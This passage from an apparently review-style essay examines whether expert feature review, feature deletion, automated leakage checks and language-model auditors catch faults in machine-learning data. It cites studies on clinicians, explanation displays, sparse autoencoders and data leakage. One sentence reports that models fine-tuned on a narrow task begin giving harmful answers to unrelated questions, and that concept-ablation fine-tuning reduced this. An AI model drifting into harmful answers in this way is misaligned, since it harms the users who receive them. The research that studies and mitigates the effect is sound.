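Displays may also encourage people to stop looking too soon. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) gave 119 machine learning practitioners the same census data, with the filled-in ages and the duplicated education feature, and asked five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model. People without ready-made displays, who had to write code for most of what they wanted to see, averaged about 20 minutes and got 59% of the answers right. People with displays took three to five minutes and got 41% to 44% right. They often went wrong by choosing whatever looked most obvious on a chart. Interactive displays took more effort and were no better.

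These scores measure how well people understood the data and the model, not how often they detected the planted faults. A nurse couldn't write code as the first group did, but might learn more from 20 minutes with a sample of patient files than from five minutes with a chart.

### Clinicians and biased advice

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments with medical professionals. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants reviewed descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

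Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that one biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps. For the biased models, these highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, such as areas of low bone density.

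The standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them. Heat maps therefore reduced the loss by about 2 points, which could be chance. The 95% confidence interval for that reduction runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the true effect could also be more than half the loss.

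This is good evidence that clinicians can make wrong diagnoses by following a bad model, but only indirect evidence about feature review. The clinicians were diagnosing patients, not judging the model, and each saw only three biased predictions. The heat maps were also hard to interpret. To object to the age shortcut, a clinician would have had to notice that the highlighted bone was thin, remember that thin bones are common in old age, and guess that the model was using age.

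In a 2022 experiment reported in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men, despite the clinicians' expertise. When the system only flagged something about the case and left the decision open, both groups kept to their original, unbiased judgements. Blind rating similarly leaves the judgement to the clinicians.

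Heat maps may add little for specialists even when the model is sound. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

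### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) had more hopeful results for explanation displays than the housing experiments did. It tested five kinds of display on people who were not machine learning experts, using biased models. The better people understood a display, the more bias they perceived and the less they trusted the model. So the older finding that transparency hides mistakes doesn't hold for every display and every fault. Unlike a filled-in age, unfair treatment is something many people know to look for.

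In the same study, the researchers could raise people's trust by making the model fairer or by redesigning the display. A company could therefore avoid objections by changing the display without fixing the model.

*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) found that adding material such as accuracy statistics to the explanation of a discriminatory model could win it unjustified support, though the study's three groups had only 27 or 28 people each. It is natural to show reviewers accuracy statistics, but a model trained and tested on the same bad data will often have excellent ones.

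*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,150 online participants in which uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting what a classifier would do than no explanation did. Good explanations may also go unread. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that participants did not read every explanation in detail, contrary to the researchers' assumption. A specialist whose job is to review features would presumably be more careful, but might still skim after the first hundred.

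### Who took part

The participants differed a great deal, and so did their tasks.

| Experiment | Participants | Chosen for knowing the subject? | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues, wolves | 27 graduate students | No | Judge one model |
| Ribeiro and colleagues, religion | Online workers | Basic knowledge | Choose between two models |
| Adebayo and colleagues | 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model | No | Judge a model |
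| Kaur and colleagues, 2020 | 11 data scientists, then 197 people with machine learning experience | No | Answer questions about data and a model |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | 3,800 people | No | Use a model's predictions |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 clinicians | Yes | Diagnose patients |
| *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* | 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts | Clinicians only | Choose an emergency response |

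Only the last two experiments included professionals working in their own field, and neither asked them to judge a model. The religion experiment is the closest to feature review because people used what they knew about a subject to judge named features. However, their knowledge was only basic, and they had a clean model for comparison.

The planted faults also took little expertise to recognise. Anyone can tell that a tag has nothing to do with a dog's breed, so if people miss the fault, the display probably didn't make clear that the model relied on the tag. By contrast, a lay person could read "Hepandensovirus" at the top of a list and not know that it infects crustaceans. These experiments therefore test explanations more than expert judgement.

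Nobody seems to have run a direct test yet. Researchers could show nurses or radiologists lists of features from several models, some trained on data with a planted fault, and ask which features make no sense. They could then count the faults that the experts caught and the sound features that they rejected.

### Would tables and rules be easier to judge?

Much of the evidence against feature review comes from tests of heat maps, which may be unusually hard to judge. A heat map shows which part of an image mattered but not why. If a bone is highlighted, the reason could be its density, its position or the brightness of the X-ray. A rule such as "if the patient is 80 or older, then pneumonia is likely" avoids this guesswork. Adebayo and colleagues note that they tested only images and that their findings may not carry over to other kinds of data.

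Some named features stand out at once. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large number of hospital records, without anyone selecting the features first. A visit from a priest was one of its strong predictors of imminent death.

The 2020 survey by Kaur and colleagues supports part of this reply. People read risk curves more accurately and with less effort than SHAP displays, and when the feature names were scrambled, those with curves were more skeptical of the model. Caruana, who built the pneumonia model out of such curves, was one of the researchers. But the census data was a table with familiar features, and most of the data scientists still missed its faults. The one who said the jump at age 38 "makes sense" was using risk curves, where such a jump should be easiest to see. The housing models also used only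 a few named features, and seeing how they worked still made people worse at catching mistakes.

Even when experts can read a feature, they will reject it only if it seems wrong to them. Pneumonia is more common in old people, so a doctor might approve the rule about patients over 80 even though the model ignores everything else about them. The priest's visit is plausible too, because families and staff often send for a priest when a patient is dying. A clinician could reasonably accept that feature, but the model would go wrong if the hospital began offering such visits to every patient.

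## What happens when the features experts reject are removed?

After an expert rejects a feature, the quickest response is to delete it and retrain the model. In several experiments, people who were not machine learning specialists made such changes and usually improved the model. But the experiments used different measures of improvement, and some of the gains might not hold on new data.

### Health workers edit a diabetes dataset

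In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) gave 70 health workers 15 minutes to improve a model that predicts diabetes. All had cared for patients with the disease. The training data covered 768 women and eight features, such as blood pressure and body-mass index. Participants could drop a feature, set limits that excluded patients with extreme values, or let software correct common problems. After each change the system retrained the model and displayed its new accuracy.

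The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three displays. The first described the data, for example by plotting the spread of each feature's values. The second described the model with an importance ranking and if-then rules. The third combined the two.

| Display | People | Share who raised the accuracy, as published |
|---|---|---|
| Data and model | 18 | 88.8% |
| Data only | 25 | 59.25% |
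| Model only | 27 | 40% |

The last two percentages can't be right for these group sizes, since 59.25% of 25 people is 14.8 people. They fit if the sizes are swapped, as 16 of 27 and 10 of 25. The data group probably did better, because *Lessons Learned from EXMOS User Studies* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2023) also puts it slightly ahead. Perhaps the researchers divided each count by the other group's size, in which case the correct figures are 64% and 37%. The difference in accuracy between these two groups was not statistically significant.

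The 88.8% success rate probably overstates how well the combined display worked. The researchers recruited 92 people and excluded 22 who did not finish the tasks or the questions. If each group began with about 31 people, about 13 of those excluded were in the combined display group, far more than in the others. That group also reported the heaviest workload. Counting the excluded people as failures would lower its success rate to 16 of 31, or 52%, about the same as the data group's rate calculated the same way.

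Feature review most resembles the model-only condition, where fewer than half the participants succeeded. In separate interviews with 30 health workers, 16 indicated that displays of the model were not enough on their own. One said that some specialists might consider insulin important for predicting diabetes but that nurses don't. The features that get deleted may therefore depend on who reviews them.

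Success in this study meant higher accuracy on the same flawed dataset. The researchers chose it partly for its faults, which include an abnormally high number of zeros. A living patient can't have a blood pressure of zero, so these zeros are presumably missing measurements. Participants could raise the accuracy without finding out why the measurements were missing. They could also try several changes and keep whichever scored best. No group worked without a display, so we don't know how many would have succeeded by trial and error. The researchers also did not test the edited models on patients from elsewhere.

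One person interviewed saw the extreme values and suspected that "there's something wrong in the system" rather than with the patients, which was a reason to investigate. Another deleted the extreme values and said, "I trust the system better now", despite having removed the evidence that would have justified an investigation.

### Editing by hand or by software

*Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2025) later tested whether the experts' own choices mattered. In the experiment, 74 health workers used the combined display and had ten minutes with the same kind of diabetes data. Half edited the data by hand, and the other half could only choose which automatic corrections to apply.

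Of those who edited by hand, 84% raised the model's accuracy, compared with 67% of those who used the software. Individual attempts by hand also succeeded more often (71% against 51%). The two groups retrained the model about equally often, so the first group's lead did not come from more attempts, though some of it could come from having more kinds of change to choose from. Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2024), in *An Explanatory Model Steering System for Collaboration between Domain Experts and AI*, also report that people with more experience in their field were more effective at editing by hand, which suggests that subject knowledge helped.

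This study also measured success by accuracy on the flawed data. Some participants worried about damaging the data, and one wrote that "incorrect changes can be too risky." Bhattacharya and colleagues ask whether health workers should prioritize higher accuracy or better data, and recommend that they work with AI specialists.

### Deleting words and concepts

In an older experiment with a better test, Ribeiro and colleagues asked online workers to improve the newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting". The workers knew nothing about choosing features for a model. Each saw ten posts, with the ten words that had most influenced each prediction, and marked the words to delete. Ten workers did the first round. The researchers retrained the classifier separately for each of them and showed each new version to five more workers. After a third round, they had 250 classifiers.

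The workers spent just under 11 minutes on each classifier and deleted about 200 words from it. The edited classifiers did much better on religious websites, which the workers had never seen and did not know would be the test. The workers largely agreed on which words to delete. Of the 200 words, 174 were chosen by at least half of the workers and 68 by all of them.

When the researchers picked posts at random instead of picking ones that covered many influential words, the workers deleted only 157 words and the classifiers improved less.

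A useful deletion could have looked like a failure by the diabetes studies' measure of success. The version that Ribeiro and colleagues cleaned themselves did worse on posts from the original source but better on the websites.

Some image models let users remove a concept, much as they would delete a word from text. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes networks that first score an image for concepts people have chosen, then predict from those scores. A wolf detector might score "snow", "pointed ears" and "gray fur". A user who objects to "snow" can set its weight to zero.

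*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) reports a test of such deletions with 30 users. In each scenario, they deleted an average of 3.65 concepts in 34 seconds. They saw the model's accuracy only after finishing every scenario, so they couldn't succeed by trial and error as the health workers could. Their deletions improved the model about half as much as fine-tuning did, and about 80% as much as a greedy deletion procedure did.

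Deleting a concept may not remove all of its influence. Some of these models have an extra component that carries information the concepts miss, and it could still respond to snow, although deletions improved those models too. The concept scores can also be inaccurate, particularly when builders try to recover concepts from a network that never learned them separately. In one comparison in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, the average correlation between predicted and true concept values fell from 0.84 to 0.72 when the researchers recovered the concepts this way.

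### Finding readable features inside a language model

Nobody chooses a language model's concepts in advance. The model represents a text internally as long lists of numbers, and a single number often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder, which Movva and colleagues used to find features in preference data, can also separate these numbers into features a person can understand.

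Suppose that two numbers inside a model are 3 and 5. The autoencoder has learned that a female pronoun contributes the pattern (1, 1) and a mention of a hospital contributes (0, 2). It can then rebuild the numbers as:

3 × (1, 1) + 1 × (0, 2) = (3, 5)

The second number, 5, combines contributions from pronouns and hospitals, which builders can separate using the two patterns. They delete the pronoun feature by subtracting its contribution, which leaves (0, 2).

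Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained autoencoders like this on a small language model called Pythia-70M. In general form, each one rebuilds a list of numbers x as:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

Each v is a feature's pattern, each f is how strongly that feature is present, and b is a constant. There are 64 times as many features as numbers in x. Training penalizes both the error and the total of the f values, so only a few features are active at once. To work out what a feature means, a person reads the texts in which it is strongest and looks at which words become more or less likely when it is removed.

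### Deleting gender from a job classifier

Marks and colleagues used these features in a method called SHIFT. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses. Every label was correct, but the composition of the data was misleading, because a classifier could get every training example right from gender alone. SHIFT then had four steps:

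1. Find the features that contribute most to the classifier's answers. There were 67.
2. Have a person judge whether each feature is relevant to the task.
3. Delete the irrelevant ones. The researchers deleted 55, including features that promoted language associated with women.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same biographies.

They tested the result on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, "matches gender" is the share of answers that agree with the stereotype, ideally 50%.

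| Classifier | Profession correct | Matches gender | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After deletion | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After deletion and further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Deleting the rejected features and then training further worked about as well as collecting balanced data. When the researchers chose the 55 features using the gender labels instead of human judgement, overall accuracy was the same, but accuracy for the worst group was lower, at 62.9%.

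However, the researchers did the judging themselves and knew how the experiment worked. They also needed no special knowledge to see that a pronoun shouldn't decide whether someone is a nurse, while a microbiologist reviewing a model of cancer would have a harder job. The autoencoders also missed 1 to 15% of the variation in the model's internal numbers, and a reviewer can't judge the part they missed.

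Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, find patterns in a model's internal numbers that correspond to unwanted concepts. They remove these patterns throughout fine-tuning, so the model has to learn the task without them. One test used models that start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on a narrow task. The method cut those answers about tenfold without changing the training data. Here too, AI researchers, not subject experts, chose what to remove.

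### Can people read single neurons?

Marks and colleagues also tried SHIFT with neurons, the individual numbers inside the model, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Crowd workers also rated the autoencoder's features as easier to interpret than neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (July 2026) still treats it as established that such features are easier to interpret.

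However, Pythia-70M is a very small model, and neurons in other models might be easier to interpret. If so, builders could show reviewers a model's own neurons instead of autoencoder features, which would avoid the autoencoder's reconstruction error. But reviewers would still need a description of each neuron in terms they understand, and a neuron with a single function can be just as misleading as a feature with a single meaning.

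### Reliance can move to another feature

Deleting one bad feature can make a model rely more on another. Suppose a hospital trains a model to give an X-ray 2 points if the patient has a fracture and 0 otherwise. In the hospital's records, every patient with a fracture has a visible crack, a scanner tag and a priority mark, and patients without fractures have none of these.

Any three weights that add up to 2 will fit these records perfectly. Many training methods tend toward the weights with the smallest sum of squares, which here are ⅔ each. A radiologist then rejects the priority mark, and the builders delete it. The two remaining weights still have to add up to 2, so each becomes 1.

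At another hospital, the three features no longer occur together:

| New patient | Correct score | Score before deletion | Score after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crack only | 2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Scanner tag only | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Priority mark only | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

The deletion reduces the error for the first and third patients but increases it for the second. If the radiologist had also rejected the scanner tag, all three scores would have been correct.

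*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) works through a similar example and then shows the effect in photographs of celebrities. The model predicted whether a person was wearing lipstick and could also use hair color and earrings. After Khani and Liang removed hair color, accuracy for people who wore earrings but no lipstick fell from 37.0% to 33.3%, because the model relied more on the earrings.

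### When deletion lowers accuracy

Sometimes builders can delete many features with little loss of performance. In *Feature engineering with clinical expert knowledge*, Roe, Jawa and colleagues (2020) predicted deaths among intensive care patients who had asthma or took asthma medication. Three of the researchers reviewed combinations of laboratory tests and treatments and kept those that made medical sense for asthma, which cut the laboratory features from 42 to 11. The AUC of their best type of model fell only from 0.69 to 0.68, while an automatic ranking did worse with 16 features (0.66). The experts evidently chose well, but this doesn't show that the other 31 features were faulty, because they may have repeated information in the 11.

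Khani and Liang found small losses on all three of their datasets when they removed a spurious feature. The overall figures hid much larger changes for particular groups. In the lipstick task, removing the earrings feature lowered overall accuracy by one point, from 83.5% to 82.5%:

| Person in the photograph | Share of photographs | Accuracy with the earrings feature | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
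| No lipstick or earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |

A team that looked only at the overall figure might put the feature back, even though removing it had greatly helped the people the model misjudged most.

The trade-off is more serious in another of their tasks, detecting abusive comments. A model may wrongly treat words such as "gay" as signs of abuse, so Khani and Liang hid these words from it. Accuracy on harmless comments containing "gay" rose by 19 points, but accuracy on abusive ones fell by 40. Some comments are abusive only because of the group they mention, and the model can't recognize them without the word. The labels also had faults, such as annotators marking "username is gay" as toxic.

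Deleting a feature can hurt even if the remaining features contain all the information needed. Suppose fever and confusion each add 2 points to a patient's true risk, and nurses visit once for a fever and twice for confusion. The training records contain only one patient, who had a fever but no confusion, one visit and a risk of 2.

Without the visits, the model gives fever a weight of 2 and confusion a weight of 0, so it misses a confused patient. With the visits, the solution with the smallest squared weights is 1 for fever and 1 for each visit. A confused patient gets two visits and so correctly scores 2. The number of visits makes up for a gap in the records, even though it doesn't cause the risk. If nurses visited confused patients less often than others, the same feature could make the prediction worse. An expert can't judge the feature's effect from its name, because the effect depends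 on patients the training data doesn't cover. Khani and Liang found that the difference between models with and without the spurious feature shrank as they added training data.

They also propose a way to remove a feature while keeping most of the accuracy. Builders use the original model to label many new examples, then train a second model on those labels without the rejected feature. In the lipstick task, this raised accuracy from 82.5% to 83.2%, close to the original 83.5%. But it would be a poor remedy for corrupted data, because the second model learns to imitate the first. If the first model relied on a leak, the second could learn to reproduce its predictions from other features that reveal the leak.

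### Strange signals that are real

Experts can also reject a feature because they don't know about a real pattern. *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* (Poplin et al., 2018) trained a network on photographs of the back of the eye. The network could tell men from women with an AUC of 0.97, although eye doctors can't normally do this by looking. A reviewer might reasonably have suspected a leak, such as a clinic that photographed mostly women with one camera. But the network also worked on separate sets of patients, which makes that explanation much less likely.

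*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya et al., 2022) found that networks could identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays with AUCs above 0.9. Radiologists can't do this, and the researchers could not find a simple explanation such as differences in body size. The networks could still do it when the images were severely blurred or otherwise degraded.

A radiologist who said a model could not detect a patient's race from a medical image would be wrong, but might still be right to object to a model that uses race. If doctors have diagnosed a disease less often in Black patients, a model could learn to repeat the pattern. Rejecting the signal would not be a false veto, because the signal is real but not useful for the task. The veto would also be hard to carry out, since there is no column to delete and the information seems to be spread throughout the image.

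### When to investigate and when to delete

Builders can delete a feature on an expert's advice when the expert knows it won't be available, or won't mean the same thing, when the model is in use. The blood-pressure drug in the clinic's table is an example. A lower score on held-back records isn't a reason to keep such a feature, because those records contain the leak too. Removing mechanical ventilation from the model of COVID-19 admissions lowered its AUC, but the lower AUC better reflected how the model would perform in use.

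After deleting a feature, the builders should still find out how it got into the data, because the cause may have affected other columns. They can also test whether the remaining features predict the deleted one. In the breast cancer contest, the image features predicted whether a patient's number was in the lowest range with an AUC of 0.865, so deleting the patient numbers would not have removed the leak.

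If a feature matters but its values are wrong, the builders should usually recover the true values or mark them as missing rather than delete the feature. Blood pressure is relevant to diabetes even when some readings are zero, and coma scores are relevant to survival even when staff can't assess patients on ventilators. If the intensive care researchers had deleted their twelve most disputed rules, they might never have learned that the coma scores were wrong, and they would have lost some rules that were probably sound.

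When an expert rejects a feature only because it makes no sense, the model's builders should investigate before deleting it. They can train the model with and without the feature and compare the two versions at a hospital with different equipment and staff. If the feature helps only at the original hospital, they should probably delete it. If it also helps elsewhere, it may reflect a real pattern, as with the retinal photographs.

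If the model is already making decisions about patients and the suspected fault could hurt them, the hospital should stop using it for those decisions until someone has investigated. Deleting the feature and carrying on would be quicker, but it would put an untested new model into use, and its mistakes could affect different patients.

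## What do automated checks catch that experts miss?

Builders can use software to check the records and code without waiting for an expert to object to a feature. These checks can find faults that no list of features would show, such as the same X-ray appearing in both the training and test data. They are much worse at catching values that look valid but don't mean what the builders think.

### Comparing data with a description

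*Data validation* compares data with a schema, a description of what each column should contain. A schema for the clinic's table might require an age between 18 and 110 and a "yes" or "no" for the blood-pressure drug. A program then reports every record that breaks these rules. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) argues that errors in the input data can cancel out any gains in speed and accuracy from better training methods. Google's validation tool is part of TFX, its system for running machine learning in products. According to the documentation from TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software, the tool can create a schema automatically from the data and helps builders find missing values, values outside the expected range, and labels accidentally included as features.

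A schema created from bad data may accept it. For example, a program could easily learn from the pneumonia records that a heart rate of zero is normal, while a nurse writing the schema by hand would rule it out. The oxygen ratios filled in with the average in the intensive care data would pass the nurse's schema, because the average is a realistic value. But a program that counts repeated values would find them at once.

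Builders can also compare the training data with the data the model receives in use. In the earlier example of a dosing model that starts receiving weights in pounds, the average weight might jump from 75 to 165, so this comparison would reveal the bug on the first day. The comparison can't reveal a fault that affects both sets equally.

### Finding leaks in code

Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022), in *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, built a program that finds leakage by reading code without running it. It works in four steps:

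1. Follow each dataset through the code, from loading to training and testing.
2. Mark the operations that combine information from several rows, such as taking an average, and those that copy rows.
3. Identify the training and test data from standard commands such as "fit" and "predict".
4. Report a leak if test rows, or anything calculated from them, can reach the training data. Also report one if the builders used the same test data repeatedly and have no fresh test data left.

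The paper gives an example of a dataset with 200 rows and 10,000 features, where all the values and labels are random. No model can do better than about 50% on such data. But if the code picks the 25 most predictive features before splitting the rows, the reported accuracy is 76%.

The researchers labeled 100 notebooks (documents that combine code and results) by hand to test the program. It could analyze 94 of them, and in those it found 40 of the 59 leaks (68%) and raised one false alarm. The person who did the labeling also made mistakes, and had to correct the labels for 7 of the 100 notebooks after checking them against the program's results and talking with a colleague.

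The program took about three seconds per notebook. It reported leakage in 29.6% of 107,603 public notebooks, and in 16.2% of the tutorials among them. Yang and colleagues measured how often leakage occurs, not how much it raises scores, so some of these leaks may have little effect.

They left out features that give away the label and splits that ignore links between records, because finding those takes a deep understanding of what the data mean. *Prompting is not enough* (2026) describes a leak of this kind in 21 recordings of children's medical appointments. Two patients had two recordings each, so a model could train on one recording and be tested on the same patient's other one. A program could easily prevent this, but only if someone specifies which recordings belong to the same patient.

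Later tools make these checks easier to use but not clearly more accurate. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) put Yang and colleagues' method into a popular code editor and added suggested fixes. It relied on the original accuracy figures. *scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) used a small language model to look for 66 kinds of mistake in scientific code. On Yang and colleagues' labeled notebooks, it found every case of early preprocessing, but about a third of its warnings were wrong. It found only 18% of the cases where builders reused test data, and none of the cases where test rows overlapped with training rows.

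AI systems that write code also need such checks. *MLE-STAR* (2025) describes an AI agent that builds models and uses a language model to check every script it writes for leakage.

### Columns that give away the answer

Some leaks are in the data rather than the code, and builders can look for them by training a model on one column at a time. Galal (2026) did this in *Provenance, Not Behaviour* with a widely used dataset for detecting attacks on industrial devices. The dataset's instructions recommend treating seven columns as categories, including the method of a web request. For four of the seven, a model trained on that column alone could separate attacks from normal traffic with 100% accuracy.

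The cause was an inconsistency in how the dataset wrote zeros. It recorded a zero when a message had no web request, but its makers had processed attacks and normal traffic separately, and one set of files used "0" while the other used "0.0". A model could therefore use the format of the zero to tell whether a row was an attack. After the format was corrected, the best model scored 0.95 on a measure similar to F1.

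A security specialist would expect web requests to help reveal an attack, so they would have no reason to reject these columns. Looking at the values might not have helped either, because common software converts both spellings to the same number when it loads the file. Galal suggests that this is why nobody had reported the problem.

Programs can also test whether features use information from the future. In *OncoTraj* (2026), a project on predicting when lung cancer becomes resistant to a drug, two features included tumor samples taken after the prediction date. The team fixed them and added an automatic test that builds the features twice, once normally and once after deleting every record from after that date. If the two versions differ, a feature is using later data.

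This test would probably have caught a similar problem in *Why Tabular Foundation Models Excel on Relational Data They Have Never Seen* (2026). An AI agent had written two features that were supposed to summarize the past week's labels, but they could include labels from later in the same week. The researchers found them by reading the agent's work and asking the agent to check itself. The features' names contained "hist", so an expert reading a list of features would have assumed they covered only the past.

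### Valid values with the wrong meaning

A number can pass all these checks and still mislead a model. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, studied predictions of whether cancer drug trials would run to completion. Before a trial starts, the enrollment field in the public registry shows the planned number of patients. Afterward, it shows the number who joined, which is usually low for a trial that stopped early. The median was 296 patients for completed trials and 96 for stopped ones.

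| What the model or ranking used | AUC |
|---|---|
| All fields, with actual enrollment | 0.716 |
| All fields, without enrollment | 0.556 |
| Actual enrollment alone | 0.659 |
| Planned enrollment alone | 0.455 |

Every enrollment figure was correct and within a sensible range. Testing the column alone would not have raised much suspicion, because an ordinary useful feature might also have an AUC of 0.659. Enrollment was by far the most important feature in the model, but a cancer doctor could explain that by assuming large trials have more money and better management. Someone who had run a trial and updated its registry entry would know that the enrollment figure changes. Fezzi confirmed the leak by looking up earlier versions of each entry, which the registry keeps.

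Trying other kinds of model doesn't reveal a feature that leaks the outcome. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained ten kinds of model to identify people who had had a heart attack. All ten had an AUC of about 0.89, partly because they shared the same leak. When the researchers removed two features that often follow a heart attack, a diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, every model's AUC fell by about 0.05.

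Knowledge of the subject can also reveal that a label is useless. After the OncoTraj team fixed its two features, the model still did no better than chance. The label recorded whether a patient's cancer ever progressed, and an oncologist could have pointed out before anyone built a model that nearly every patient's cancer eventually progresses on this drug.

### Testing on later or outside data

Testing a model on new data reveals a fault in the training data only if the new data doesn't have the same fault. Fezzi's model was trained on trials that started by 2015 and tested on later ones, but the registry recorded enrollment the same way throughout, so the test didn't expose the leak. Tests of the intensive care models had a similar problem until Gennatas and colleagues used records that the publishers had coded differently.

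The test is more useful when builders change whatever the model might depend on. After Galal rebuilt the attack dataset without the spelling problem, a model appeared to be 99.9% accurate. Galal then left one device's normal traffic out of training and tested the model on it. This made little difference for most of the sensors, but for a device that used a different protocol, common in controlling pumps and valves, accuracy fell to about 51%, roughly the same as guessing. The dataset covered too few kinds of device, even though its records contained no error.

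### Checklists

Kapoor and Narayanan designed *model info sheets*, checklists in which researchers argue step by step that their model has no leakage. According to their page at Princeton University, the sheets would have exposed the leaks in all four civil-war papers, though nobody could have found those leaks by reading the papers. They acknowledge that researchers can still make false claims on a sheet, and that checking those claims requires working code and data.

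REFORMS is a broader checklist of 32 items agreed on by 19 researchers from several fields. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* explains that it also covers errors of interpretation, such as failing to define exactly what a model predicts. That could help catch a wrong objective, which no check of the records can find. Neither checklist comes with a detection rate, and the people who made the claim about the civil-war papers did so in hindsight, after they had found the leaks.

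### Language models as reviewers

Language models cover most subjects to some degree and can process thousands of features without fatigue. *RADAR* (2025) tests whether they detect implausible values in tables, such as a taxi ride that covers an enormous distance in a few minutes.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on models that predict what happens to patients after a stroke. They made 24 flawed copies of eight sound models. In some, a risk factor such as drowsiness lowered the predicted risk instead of raising it. Others underestimated the risk for one group of patients or had a sudden jump in predicted risk at some age or blood pressure. GPT-6 Astra could only submit invented patients and see the predictions. It audited each model three times.

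It found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits and listed it first in 68 of those. But it also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of the sound models. Of the reports that a program could check, 60% failed, and most of those described something real but very small.

The flaws were large, and the instructions named the three kinds to look for. Liu and Yang also added them to the models' output rather than to the training data, so the test doesn't show whether a language model could trace a flaw to its source. A script written to find these flaws caught all 24. The study didn't include clinicians for comparison.

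Other work compares language models with experts, but on different tasks. In *SurroPilot* (2026), models chose which patient characteristics to account for when analyzing a clinical trial, and GPT-5.4 picked 88% of the ones experts had picked. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) had models and three experts assess papers on microbes and cancer. The models mentioned most of the points that at least one expert raised. They also agreed with one another more than the experts did, so asking three models may be less useful than asking three people.

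Language models may also favor textbook knowledge. *LLM4CKD* (2026) reports that they ranked well-known risks for kidney disease, such as diabetes and obesity, above features that mattered more in the patients being studied. A model with this bias might usefully flag a hospital's peculiar data, but it might also approve any familiar name, such as Streptococcus in the cancer data.

*When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?* (Memar, Wang and Agah, 2026) found that ordinary statistical methods usually chose features better than language models did. However, the models were small and fairly old, and the test measured only how well the chosen features predicted the label, so a leaky feature would score very well.

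A language model can also help decide which labels a doctor should reread. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the answers in a test of medical calculations, and a doctor looked at seven of the answers it flagged. Seven is too few to estimate an error rate, but the approach saves a doctor from rereading every answer.

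### Matching faults to checks

| Fault | Checks that can find it | Would a feature list show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome proxies, such as a drug that follows the diagnosis | Testing one column at a time; rebuilding features without later records; asking when staff record the value | Often |
| Duplicates | Comparing training and test records | No |
| Early preprocessing | Software that reads the code | No |
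| Random label errors | Confident learning; relabeling a sample | No |
| Systematic label errors | Relabeling with an independent measurement; comparing hospitals | Sometimes |
| Miscoded values | A schema written by an expert; counting repeated values; blind risk ratings | Sometimes |
| Serving bugs | Comparing training data with data in use | No |
| Wrong objective | Asking what the label means and what decision depends on it | Sometimes |

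An expert reviewing features therefore helps little with four of the eight faults, and software can find all four. The expert is most useful for outcome proxies, miscoded values, systematic label errors and wrong objectives, where someone has to know how the records were created.

### What an alarm and silence are worth

How much should an expert's opinion change the builders' minds? Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of datasets are corrupted. Experts flag 40% of the corrupted ones and wrongly flag 10% of the sound ones. A thousand datasets then divide like this:

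| | Corrupted | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 120 | 720 |

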